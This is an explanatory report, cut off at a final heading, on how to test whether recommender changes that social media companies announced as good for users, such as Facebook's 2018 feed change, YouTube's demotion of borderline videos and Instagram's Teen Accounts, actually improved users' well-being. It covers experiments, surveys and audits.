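# Measuring whether recommender changes announced as well-being improvements helped users

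## Feed ranking and the changes companies said would help users

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each social media user sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all run one, because friends, followed accounts and strangers publish far more than anyone could read. By 2016, just before Instagram began ranking its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most large services rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is anything users do that a service can count, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

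Since 2018, several companies have changed their services and told the public that the changes would be good for users. Counting clicks cannot establish whether they were, because that depends partly on users' well-being, meaning how people say their lives are going when asked about mood, anxiety, loneliness or satisfaction.

### How a feed gets its order

To rank posts in Facebook's Feed, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first gathers recent posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those it has flagged for breaking its rules. It then feeds thousands of "signals" about the user, the post and the post's author into more than 100 prediction models. Most of these models estimate one possible reaction, such as how likely the user is to comment or how long they will watch. At least one predicts whether the user would call the post "worth your time" in a survey.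 Meta trains the models on past behaviour, and Narayanan summarises their task as working out how similar users engaged with similar posts.

The predictions then become a single number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram's feed, where they worked on it at Meta:

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + … + wₙpₙ(c)

Here c is a candidate post, p₁(c) is the predicted probability that the user will take the first action on it, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that action. The second pair might be for a comment and the third for a share. The feed shows posts from highest score to lowest. The version used in practice is more complicated. It multiplies some groups of terms together, and some of its predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities.

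Three invented posts show the effect of the weights. Suppose the service predicts only three actions for one user: a like, a comment, and staying on the post for 30 seconds. It first weights these actions 1, 2 and 3, which favours viewing time, then switches to 1, 15 and 0.5, which favours conversation.

| Invented post | Like | Comment | Stay 30 seconds | Score, viewing weights | Score, conversation weights |
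|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.72 (third) | 1.25 (second) |
| An argument about a local election | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.19 (second) | 2.00 (first) |
| A stranger's cooking clip | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.92 (first) | 0.55 (third) |

Under the conversation weights, the photo's score is 1 × 0.30 + 15 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.25. The posts and predictions are the same in both columns, but the clip has dropped from first place to last. The cousin's photo has moved up, as a company hoping to bring families together would want, but the election post has also moved up and now leads the feed. For a user less inclined to argue, the chance of a comment on the election post might be 0.05 instead of 0.12. Its score would then be 0.95, and the photo would come first. The same change of weights can therefore affect users differently, so nobody can determine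 its effect from the weights alone.

Real weights look odder than these. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian technology site, that X had published its working weights on 13 August 2026. JOPR's code walkthrough, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not a count of actions already taken, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers concluded. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would never affect the order of posts.

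Companies can also change a post's score after calculating the weighted sum. According to JOPR, X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each additional post by the same author. A company that wants to show less of some kind of content can demote it in the same way without changing the weights.

Platforms change these settings often, as Narayanan noted of ranking weights in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written after Twitter, now X, first released ranking code in 2023. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick counts four changes since August 2026 to X's penalty for a predicted "not interested", from −43.2 to −55.72. The thread is a weak source for the exact figures, but frequent changes are plausible, because Chen and colleagues write that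 Instagram can add a new term to its formula in hours and remove it just as fast. Anyone who evaluates "the new feed" therefore has to say which version they studied and on what dates.

### Why companies rank by engagement, and why some people came to doubt it

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a good reputation, but its software can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show someone next. It can use engagement, because users react to each post, or don't, within seconds. Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for the company's larger goals, which means that it is easy to count and stands in for them.

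The proxy works well for one of those goals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop of platform staff and academics, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, their time on the service had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Engagement prediction may not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary feeds in these comparisons had many other components.

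Instagram's engineers tune the weights in its ranking formula by testing settings on live users to find those that do best on a few company-wide targets. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users, which both count people showing up, as the core measures of visits and retention.

A respectable argument for ranking feeds by what people choose is that an engineer needs a good reason to overrule a choice people keep making. Narayanan describes this deference as a working principle among platform engineers, who assume that if users really want more of something, the software will detect it without anyone's help.

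Engagement data include reactions such as swipes and pauses, which take no thought. Narayanan argues that feeds built on such reactions cater to impulse, as when a user lingers on an angry video, enjoys it and regrets it later. Critics who make this argument contrast engagement with considered interests, meaning what a person would want for themselves after informed reflection. Even a like carries less information about a post than it seems to. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 on Instagram between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects how often that person likes posts in general.

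People inside the companies also had doubts. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A year later, an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. Cunningham and colleagues cite both and add that many of the platform staff at their workshop had seen the same negative relationship between engagement and quality and thought it was large.

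In a later experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and a language model scored posts for those values. The resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based order. This is good evidence that the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show whether users would be better off with the value-based feed. Removing ranking altogether is not an obvious solution either. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts per day than the group with the ranked feed, which also had quality measures built in.

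In December 2017, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke argued in *Hard Questions* that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. They wrote that passive scrolling tends to leave people feeling worse, while messages and comments exchanged with close friends are associated with better moods and less loneliness. They cited an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students who posted or talked to friends there. Much of the evidence for the benefits of active use was weaker because it followed people who had chosen how much to interact, and people who already feel well may write to their friends more.

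None of the studies they described changed a feed. The finding that people who talk to friends feel better doesn't establish that a feed that produces more comments will make people feel better. A comment under a stranger's political post may not be the kind of talk the researchers studied. Liking a post is also an interaction, and one of the studies they cited found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

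### The announcements

Even so, the research had consequences. Surveys by Facebook's well-being team helped to drive the company's 2018 ranking change, according to Abril (2019), in *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed*. Five announcements, in order, make up the main record of changes that companies presented as good for their users:

- January 2018, Facebook. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and would put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses. The score behind the change was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted sum of likes, comments, reshares and similar acts, whose exact weights became public only later.
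- January 2019, YouTube. YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people harmfully, such as promotions of phony miracle cures. It expected the change to touch less than 1% of its content and to give its community a better experience.
- 2019 to 2021, Instagram. The service began hiding like counts from some users in 2019, to see whether this might "depressurize" the experience. In May 2021 Facebook, as the parent company was then still called, gave everyone on Instagram the choice to hide them, and said the same controls would reach Facebook within weeks.
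- March 2023, TikTok. The company announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reach it can enter a passcode and carry on, which TikTok presented as a prompt to make an active decision.
- September 2024, Instagram. Meta began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can message them, limit sensitive content and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

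The first two are changes to ranking, so they alter which posts reach a user and in what order. Hidden like counts and the TikTok limit change the interface or account settings and leave the scoring formula as it was. Teen Accounts are mostly settings, but their limits on sensitive content also affect what the recommender may show.

The difference matters to an evaluator because users can see whether like counts are gone but can't see a new set of weights. Hiding like counts may also affect ranking, since people may then like fewer posts, and the prediction models are trained partly on likes. But the companies made the same sort of promise about both kinds of change, and the same methods can test it. The promises now matter in court as well. Meta was pointing to a long history of protecting its youngest users as it fought a wave of lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *Meta defends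 its child safety efforts* (2026).

### Three ideas for reading a test result

If a company changes its feed in January and its users report better moods in May, the arrival of spring may explain the improvement. Comparing people who turned on a new setting with people who did not is no more reliable, because people who look for a way to hide like counts probably differ from other users to begin with.

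A randomised experiment avoids both problems by choosing at random who receives the change. Large groups will be nearly alike at the start in age, temperament and everything else, so the experimenter can attribute a later difference to the change, within a margin of error. Companies run such tests constantly and call them A/B tests. Cunningham and colleagues say that tests for launch decisions usually last one to two weeks. To measure slower effects, a company can keep a holdout group of users on the old version for months.

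Surveys use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. In a hypothetical test, people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, the SD is 2 points, and the group with the new feed averages 0.1 points higher. The effect is 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Few individuals would notice, but the effect might still matter across a billion users.

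A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. With two groups of n people each, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) SD on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, the invented result of 0.05 SD has an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The change may have helped a little or done slight harm, so a company that reported "no effect" would be claiming more than it knew. With 50,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.04 and 0.06, which excludes zero. Researchers call such a result statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, even if the effect is too small to matter.

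The simple comparison between the two groups is also valid only if one person's feed does not affect anyone else, which is often false on a social network. If new weights lead some users to write angrier posts, their friends in the comparison group will read those posts too. This effect on people who never received the change is called a spillover, and the comparison can miss it entirely.

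## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

To test the claim that a change is "good for users", researchers must specify what changed, for whom, compared with what, on which outcome and over how long. If any of these details is missing, a disappointing result is easy to explain away. For TikTok's default 60-minute limit for teenagers, a testable claim might be that, among American users aged 13 to 17, turning the limit on by default rather than leaving it off lowers the share who say, three months after the change, that the app made them lose sleep in the past two weeks.

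Teenagers can override TikTok's default limit, so getting the default is different from keeping to the limit. If one in ten keeps to the limit and the default has no effect on the rest, the average effect on everyone who gets the default is a tenth of the effect on those who keep to the limit. An evaluator may want both numbers, but the smaller one is the effect of the change TikTok announced.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. The evaluator should name the groups that might be affected differently before seeing the data, because searching through dozens of groups afterwards will usually turn up one that improved by chance.

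Whether a new feed is an improvement depends on what it is compared with. It may be better than last year's feed but worse than a chronological one, and both may be worse than an evening without the app. A company that reports only the comparison with last year's feed can mislead users even if the report is true.

The time span measured matters because early results can be misleading. When Facebook ranked some users' feeds with fewer checks on quality, those users were more active by most measures after a month, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Recommenders also learn from what users do during a temporary campaign, so its effects can outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign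 to promote social good changed what the recommender learned about people, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended.

The effect of a change on user i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), where Yᵢ(1) is the user's outcome with the change and Yᵢ(0) is the same user's outcome without it. The average effect is the mean of this difference over all the users the claim covers. A user who would rate her sleep 6 out of 10 with the change and 5 without it contributes +1. No one can observe both ratings, because she either has the change or doesn't. But if users are randomly assigned to have the change or not, the mean outcome among those with it minus the mean among those without it estimates the average effect. The average effect can be zero even when the change affects every user, for example if half gain a point and the other half lose one.

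### Four levels of outcome

Outcomes for a feed change fall roughly into four levels, running from the posts themselves to the user's life.

| Level | Sample question or measure | Can support the claim that | Can't establish that |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users were shown | Share of posts containing insults; "Have you seen posts with nudity?" | The content of the feed changed | Anyone was better off for it |
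| How they felt at the moment | How angry, anxious, happy or sad did this post make you feel? | The post or session affected their mood | The mood lasted, or they would rather have skipped the post |
| What they judged worthwhile on reflection | Do you feel your time was well spent? | Users endorse what they got | Their lives are going better |
| Well-being over weeks | In the last two weeks, "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Life improved, by their own account | Any particular feature of the change was responsible |

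The first level is the easiest to change. If a company lowers the score of posts with nudity, fewer people will report seeing nudity. This shows that the demotion works, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the change was good for users.

The last level, which covers broad measures such as well-being, is closest to what the announcements promise. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift these measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A simple two-group experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 SD, and about 400 in each group for an effect of 0.2 SD. A well-being survey of a few hundred users would probably miss a harm of the typical size, so a result of "no significant harm" is weak evidence that the change was harmless.

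One platform at a workshop had concluded that "a narrow scope works", since it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers much more easily than it could raise their general well-being. Questions about specific experiences over a week or two, like those in Instagram's survey of bad experiences, are a useful compromise between narrow measures and general well-being. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, which lists the planned outcomes for a large test of alternative feeds, pairs the "calm and relaxed" item from the World Health Organization's five-question well-being index with "Have you experienced a meaningful connection with others on [platform]?"

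An evaluator can't assume the levels will agree. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that experiment, time on X rose while people's reported experiences on the platforms got slightly worse and their well-being showed no detectable change.

### How time spent can rise while users lose

Engagement is not one of the four levels because it records only what people did, and a company has to assume something about why they did it before treating it as a benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains the problem with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips and hopes someone will take the bowl away, but the host, meaning well, refills it. The company in the paper's mathematical model makes the same mistake. It is trying only to make users happy, but it judges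 their happiness by how much they consume.

In the model, each user is made up of two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive. "System 2" is thoughtful, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens when someone opens a video app:

- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) videos.
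- v is the average value to system 2 of a video it wants.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one video takes.
- p is the chance that a video hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when a video fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each wastes W. The expected session length T and the expected reflective value S are therefore:

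T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Now take an invented user with q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. She wants ten videos and gains 0.5 from each. The company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per session | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
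| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A company that tested the first four versions would see sessions lengthen by 40% and launch the fourth, which leaves the user with 20% of the original value. If the company went on to 0.9, this heavy user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

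Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the company leaves p at zero and instead finds videos that hold her real interest for longer, so that she wants 13 rather than ten. The session lasts 13 videos, as it did at p = 0.75, but the reflective value is 6.5 instead of 2. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Where the two goals conflict, the most engaging content is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video.

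A company can survey people on how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Under the model, the gap is an estimate of p/(1 − p), the unwanted part of the session. The gap is a bad target, though, because people who never open the app have no unwanted use. The company can also check many past experiments to see whether the changes that raised engagement tended to raise or lower satisfaction in surveys.

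### How much use people would not have chosen in advance

Experiments are needed to measure how large the unwanted part is in real life. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other.

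One intervention paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This lasting drop suggests the apps are habit-forming.

The second treatment let people set daily limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it on the spot. Although no one paid them to use the feature, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Their group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. They would probably pay to limit themselves only if they expected to want something later that they didn't approve of now.

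Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because in the model each day's overuse also strengthens the habit that leads to overuse the next day. The 22-minute figure is more reliable because it comes directly from the comparison between groups. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimated that the loss of control varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

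The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment didn't change any feed, so it can't show how much of the 31% is due to the recommender.

Overuse does not prove that people would be better off without the apps. The 2026 brief values the harm from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, but cites estimates that a single platform is worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to them. The payment raised an overall well-being index by 0.09 SD, mostly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. The limits' effect on the index, 0.04 SD, was also not significant.

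### What Twitter's feed showed people and what they said they wanted

Screen-time limits show how much people want to use a service, but not which posts they want to see there. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users about individual posts in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The key question was whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each one when using Twitter, and they could answer yes, indifferent or no.

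For each person, Milli and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the chronological tweets from the average rating of the engagement tweets, then averaged these differences across people. The SD in the table is the standard deviation of people's average ratings of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 SD |
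| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 SD |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The engagement-ranked feed easily beats a chronological one on behaviour, since people used Twitter much less with the chronological feed. When people were asked what they wanted, the ranked feed did only slightly better overall and did worse on politics. Users still wanted most of what either feed showed them. On a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes", the raw averages were 0.53 for the ranked feed and 0.51 for the chronological one, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

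Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This is weak evidence about a real feed built on stated preferences, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The main results are also limited, because they describe one moment in a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and no one lived with a different feed long enough for it to affect their well-being.

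*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch on the same platform, by then renamed X. The study surveyed 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the feed's ranking boosted correlated slightly negatively with their own, at −0.15. This mismatch was close to zero for Republicans and much stronger for Democrats.

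Epstein and colleagues attribute this partly to replies. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less well, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter published in 2023, which the paper cites, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like when ranking posts. The explanation is plausible but needs a direct test, since the analysis of personal engagement covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies are rare.

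### Measuring considered interests, and the objections

No one has a direct reading of what a person would want after informed reflection. The studies above approximate it in two ways: by asking people, and by letting them make choices in advance that bind them later. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried asking in a way that separates temptation from aspiration. They had 898 people rate how much they would "ACTUALLY" and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to read various news articles, and trained one recommender on each kind of answer. They then ran a randomised experiment with 6,488 new participants. For the 2,504 whose two recommendations would have differed, the results were (ratings are out of 7):

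| | Recommendation from actual preferences | Recommendation from ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

So the two kinds of preference differ enough for software to learn the difference. But each person read only one article and rated it immediately, which is very different from using a changed feed for months.

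The enjoyment scores lend some support to the complaint that this approach is paternalistic. People liked the tempting article more, so an evaluator who counts the ideal one as the better outcome favours one part of the person over another. Kleinberg and colleagues do this openly when they define the user's real preferences as those of system 2. Khambatta and colleagues give the usual reply, that the ideals belong to the users and differ between them, so no official or engineer decides what is good for everyone. Another reply is that a company that ranks by clicks also favours one part of the person, the impulsive one. These replies seem right, but they don't make enjoyment worthless. An evaluation should report it next to the reflective ratings so that readers can see the trade-off.

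Economists also worry that people have little reason to answer survey questions accurately. People may say they want serious journalism because it sounds good, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Randomisation removes part of this problem, because if both groups exaggerate equally, the difference between them stays the same. It fails when the change itself affects how people answer, as a banner reading "we care about your well-being" might. Milli and colleagues shuffled the tweets, which made it harder for participants to favour one feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to show its in-feed questions to only half of each group, to check whether being asked altered people's behaviour. Measuring choices that take effort also helps. Allcott and colleagues note that their participants kept resetting and obeying limits for 12 weeks, which people are unlikely to do just to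 please a researcher.

Reflection also takes effort that people scrolling on a bus may not make. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to reflect inside the feed. The tool's users rated their time as better spent than people with separate controls did, but the difference was not significant. One person in the comparison group forgot that the controls existed.

Wording may be the most practical problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" is so easy a standard to meet that it barely separates good posts from very good ones, and that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Companies can also choose a question because its answers suit them. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing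 measures of misinformation. Testing more outcomes gives a company more chances to find a favorable result. Milli and colleagues tested 26, enough that a change that did nothing would still produce about one "significant" result by chance, but they had registered their outcomes in advance and corrected for the number of tests. Someone judging a company's survey should ask for the same, and for the wordings that the company tried and dropped.

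## Checking that the announced change works as described

Before asking how users feel, an evaluator should check that the change exists and does what the company said, because a protection that never takes effect can't have helped anyone. Researchers call this check an audit, and outsiders can usually carry one out without the company's help.

Vague announcements are harder to check. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined 352 announcements and found gaps between the protection that platforms claimed and the protection their features were likely to give. Lexie Matsumoto, a New York University graduate student who has tested dozens of such features, said that companies write "We make it difficult" without describing the measures (*Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds*, The Star, 2026,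 reprinted from The New York Times). Nobody can test such a claim until someone specifies what should happen, to whom and when.

### Three kinds of audit

The simplest audit uses test accounts that imitate users. To test the claim that adults can't start private chats with teenagers who don't follow them, an auditor would:

1. Write down what each account will do and how the service should respond.
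2. Set up one account with a teenager's birth date and one with an adult's, on separate phones, with all settings left at their defaults.
3. Try to start a chat from the adult account in every way the app offers, including roundabout ones such as commenting on a post.
4. Record the screen, repeat the attempts with other accounts on other days, and score the results by rules fixed in advance.
5. Report any failure to the company and test again later.

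Test accounts can make a working feature look broken. A warning may appear only between strangers, or the company may have released it to half its users and left the test account in the other half. If a warning fails to appear in 20 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 14% of such cases (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05), but not that it never appears. It is also common for test accounts to make a broken feature look as if it works, because a new account has no friends or history, and a 15-year-old may get around a restriction in a way the tester never thought of.

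Paired accounts are better for measuring how much difference a change makes. Suppose a test account registered to a 14-year-old is shown 12 violent clips among 500 videos. To tell whether the teen filter is working, the auditor needs a second account that is registered to a 25-year-old but follows the same script on the same kind of phone. If that account is shown 30 violent clips, the filter may explain the gap of 18. But feeds also vary by chance, so the auditor should run some pairs that are identical in every respect, including age. If identical accounts often differ by 15 or 20 clips, the gap of 18 is only weak evidence that the filter works. The sample size is the number of pairs, not videos, because watching one clip to the end early on can change which videos come later. The comparison is also unreliable if the service links the two accounts through a shared network, or if the tester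 reacts differently to what each one shows.

An auditor who wants to study real behaviour can ask users to donate their data. Volunteers install a browser extension that logs what a service recommends to them, or request their records from the company and pass them on. Their feeds reflect years of real use, but people who volunteer to study a service may be unusually unhappy with it, and an extension on a computer doesn't record what the phone app recommends.

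Large audits also need software to classify the videos, and its mistakes can hide a real improvement. Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of conspiracy videos and wrongly flags 2% of all others. If the true share of conspiracy videos falls by half, from 6% to 3%, the flagged share falls from 6.7% to 4.3%, which looks like a drop of only 35%. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

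true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The correction works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. They may change, since a classifier trained on last year's conspiracy theories will probably miss some new ones.

### YouTube's recommendations and feedback buttons

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested whether YouTube kept its January 2019 promise to recommend fewer borderline videos. Starting from videos on more than a thousand popular news and information channels, their software logged about 8 million watch-next recommendations over roughly 15 months, beginning before the announcement. A classifier estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory.

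Conspiracy recommendations fell to a low in spring 2019 and then partly rebounded. By early 2020 they were about 40% less common than when YouTube made its announcement. The reduction varied by topic. YouTube had nearly stopped recommending videos claiming that the earth is flat, but it still recommended videos saying that aliens built the pyramids.

YouTube reported in December 2019 that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline content recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is compatible with the 40% drop in recommendations, because YouTube measured viewing time and used its own definition of borderline. Both figures suggest that the change was real.

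The software that measured the 40% fall wasn't logged in, so it recorded what YouTube would suggest to a viewer with no history. A person who already watched conspiracy videos could have been shown many more of them. No comparison group kept the old recommender, so some of the fall could have come from YouTube deleting channels or from people uploading fewer such videos.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used donated data to test whether viewers could steer YouTube's recommendations. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), its researchers Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky recruited 22,722 people who installed an extension that added a button for rejecting a video. They randomly assigned participants to groups that differed in which of YouTube's own feedback signals, if any, the button sent. Ricks and McCrosky then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected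 ones, using a classifier to judge similarity across more than 500 million recommendations. They compared each group with people whose button sent nothing.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People who sent "not interested" still got 89 unwanted recommendations for every 100 received by people who gave no feedback. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger causal evidence than the conspiracy study provides, although Mozilla's volunteers were not typical viewers. Participants also chose which videos to reject, so researchers didn't have to decide what was bad for them.

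YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. Whether the button "works" depends on what it is supposed to do. If "not interested" refers only to the one video, Mozilla set too high a standard. But a viewer who rejects a video of a car crash probably wants to see fewer car crashes, and an 11% reduction would be hard to notice.

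### Instagram's Teen Accounts

When Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, it said they would give parents peace of mind. The most detailed check of that promise is Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Arturo Béjar, described in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* as a former director of "Protect and Care" at Facebook, ran the first tests in March 2025. He repeated and extended them that June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay and the other campaign groups behind the report wanted new laws, but the university researchers did not contribute to the passages calling for them.

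The testers checked 47 of the 53 safety tools on Meta's own list. They set up teenagers' accounts with default settings, parents' accounts to supervise them, and accounts for adults or other teenagers who might try to make contact. They used each tool normally and also tried to get around it. A tool scored red if it was no longer available or if someone could evade it with less than three minutes' effort. It scored yellow if it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default or reducing a harm without preventing it. It scored green if it worked as described.

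| Type of protection | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and sexualised content involving minors | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Some failures were clear. Meta had announced in March 2021 that adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who didn't follow them. Four years later, an adult test account could start such a chat by commenting on a teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta had fixed this by the second round. Meta's heavily promoted "Take a Break" reminder no longer appeared in the settings. The testers marked several videos of graphic injuries "not interested" but kept getting videos of people breaking bones. Search restrictions failed on misspelled words, even when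 Meta's AI answer on the same screen correctly identified the search as being about self-harm.

Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. The complaint has some merit where the scores mix whether a tool works as announced with whether it is well designed. A tool that does exactly what Meta announced can still score yellow because users have to switch it on, which is a reasonable criticism of the design but doesn't make the announcement false. The percentages also weight every tool equally, so pinning a friendly comment counts as much as keeping adult strangers out of a child's messages. The screen recordings of particular failures are more useful than the total of 30 out of 47.

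### Four platforms in 2026

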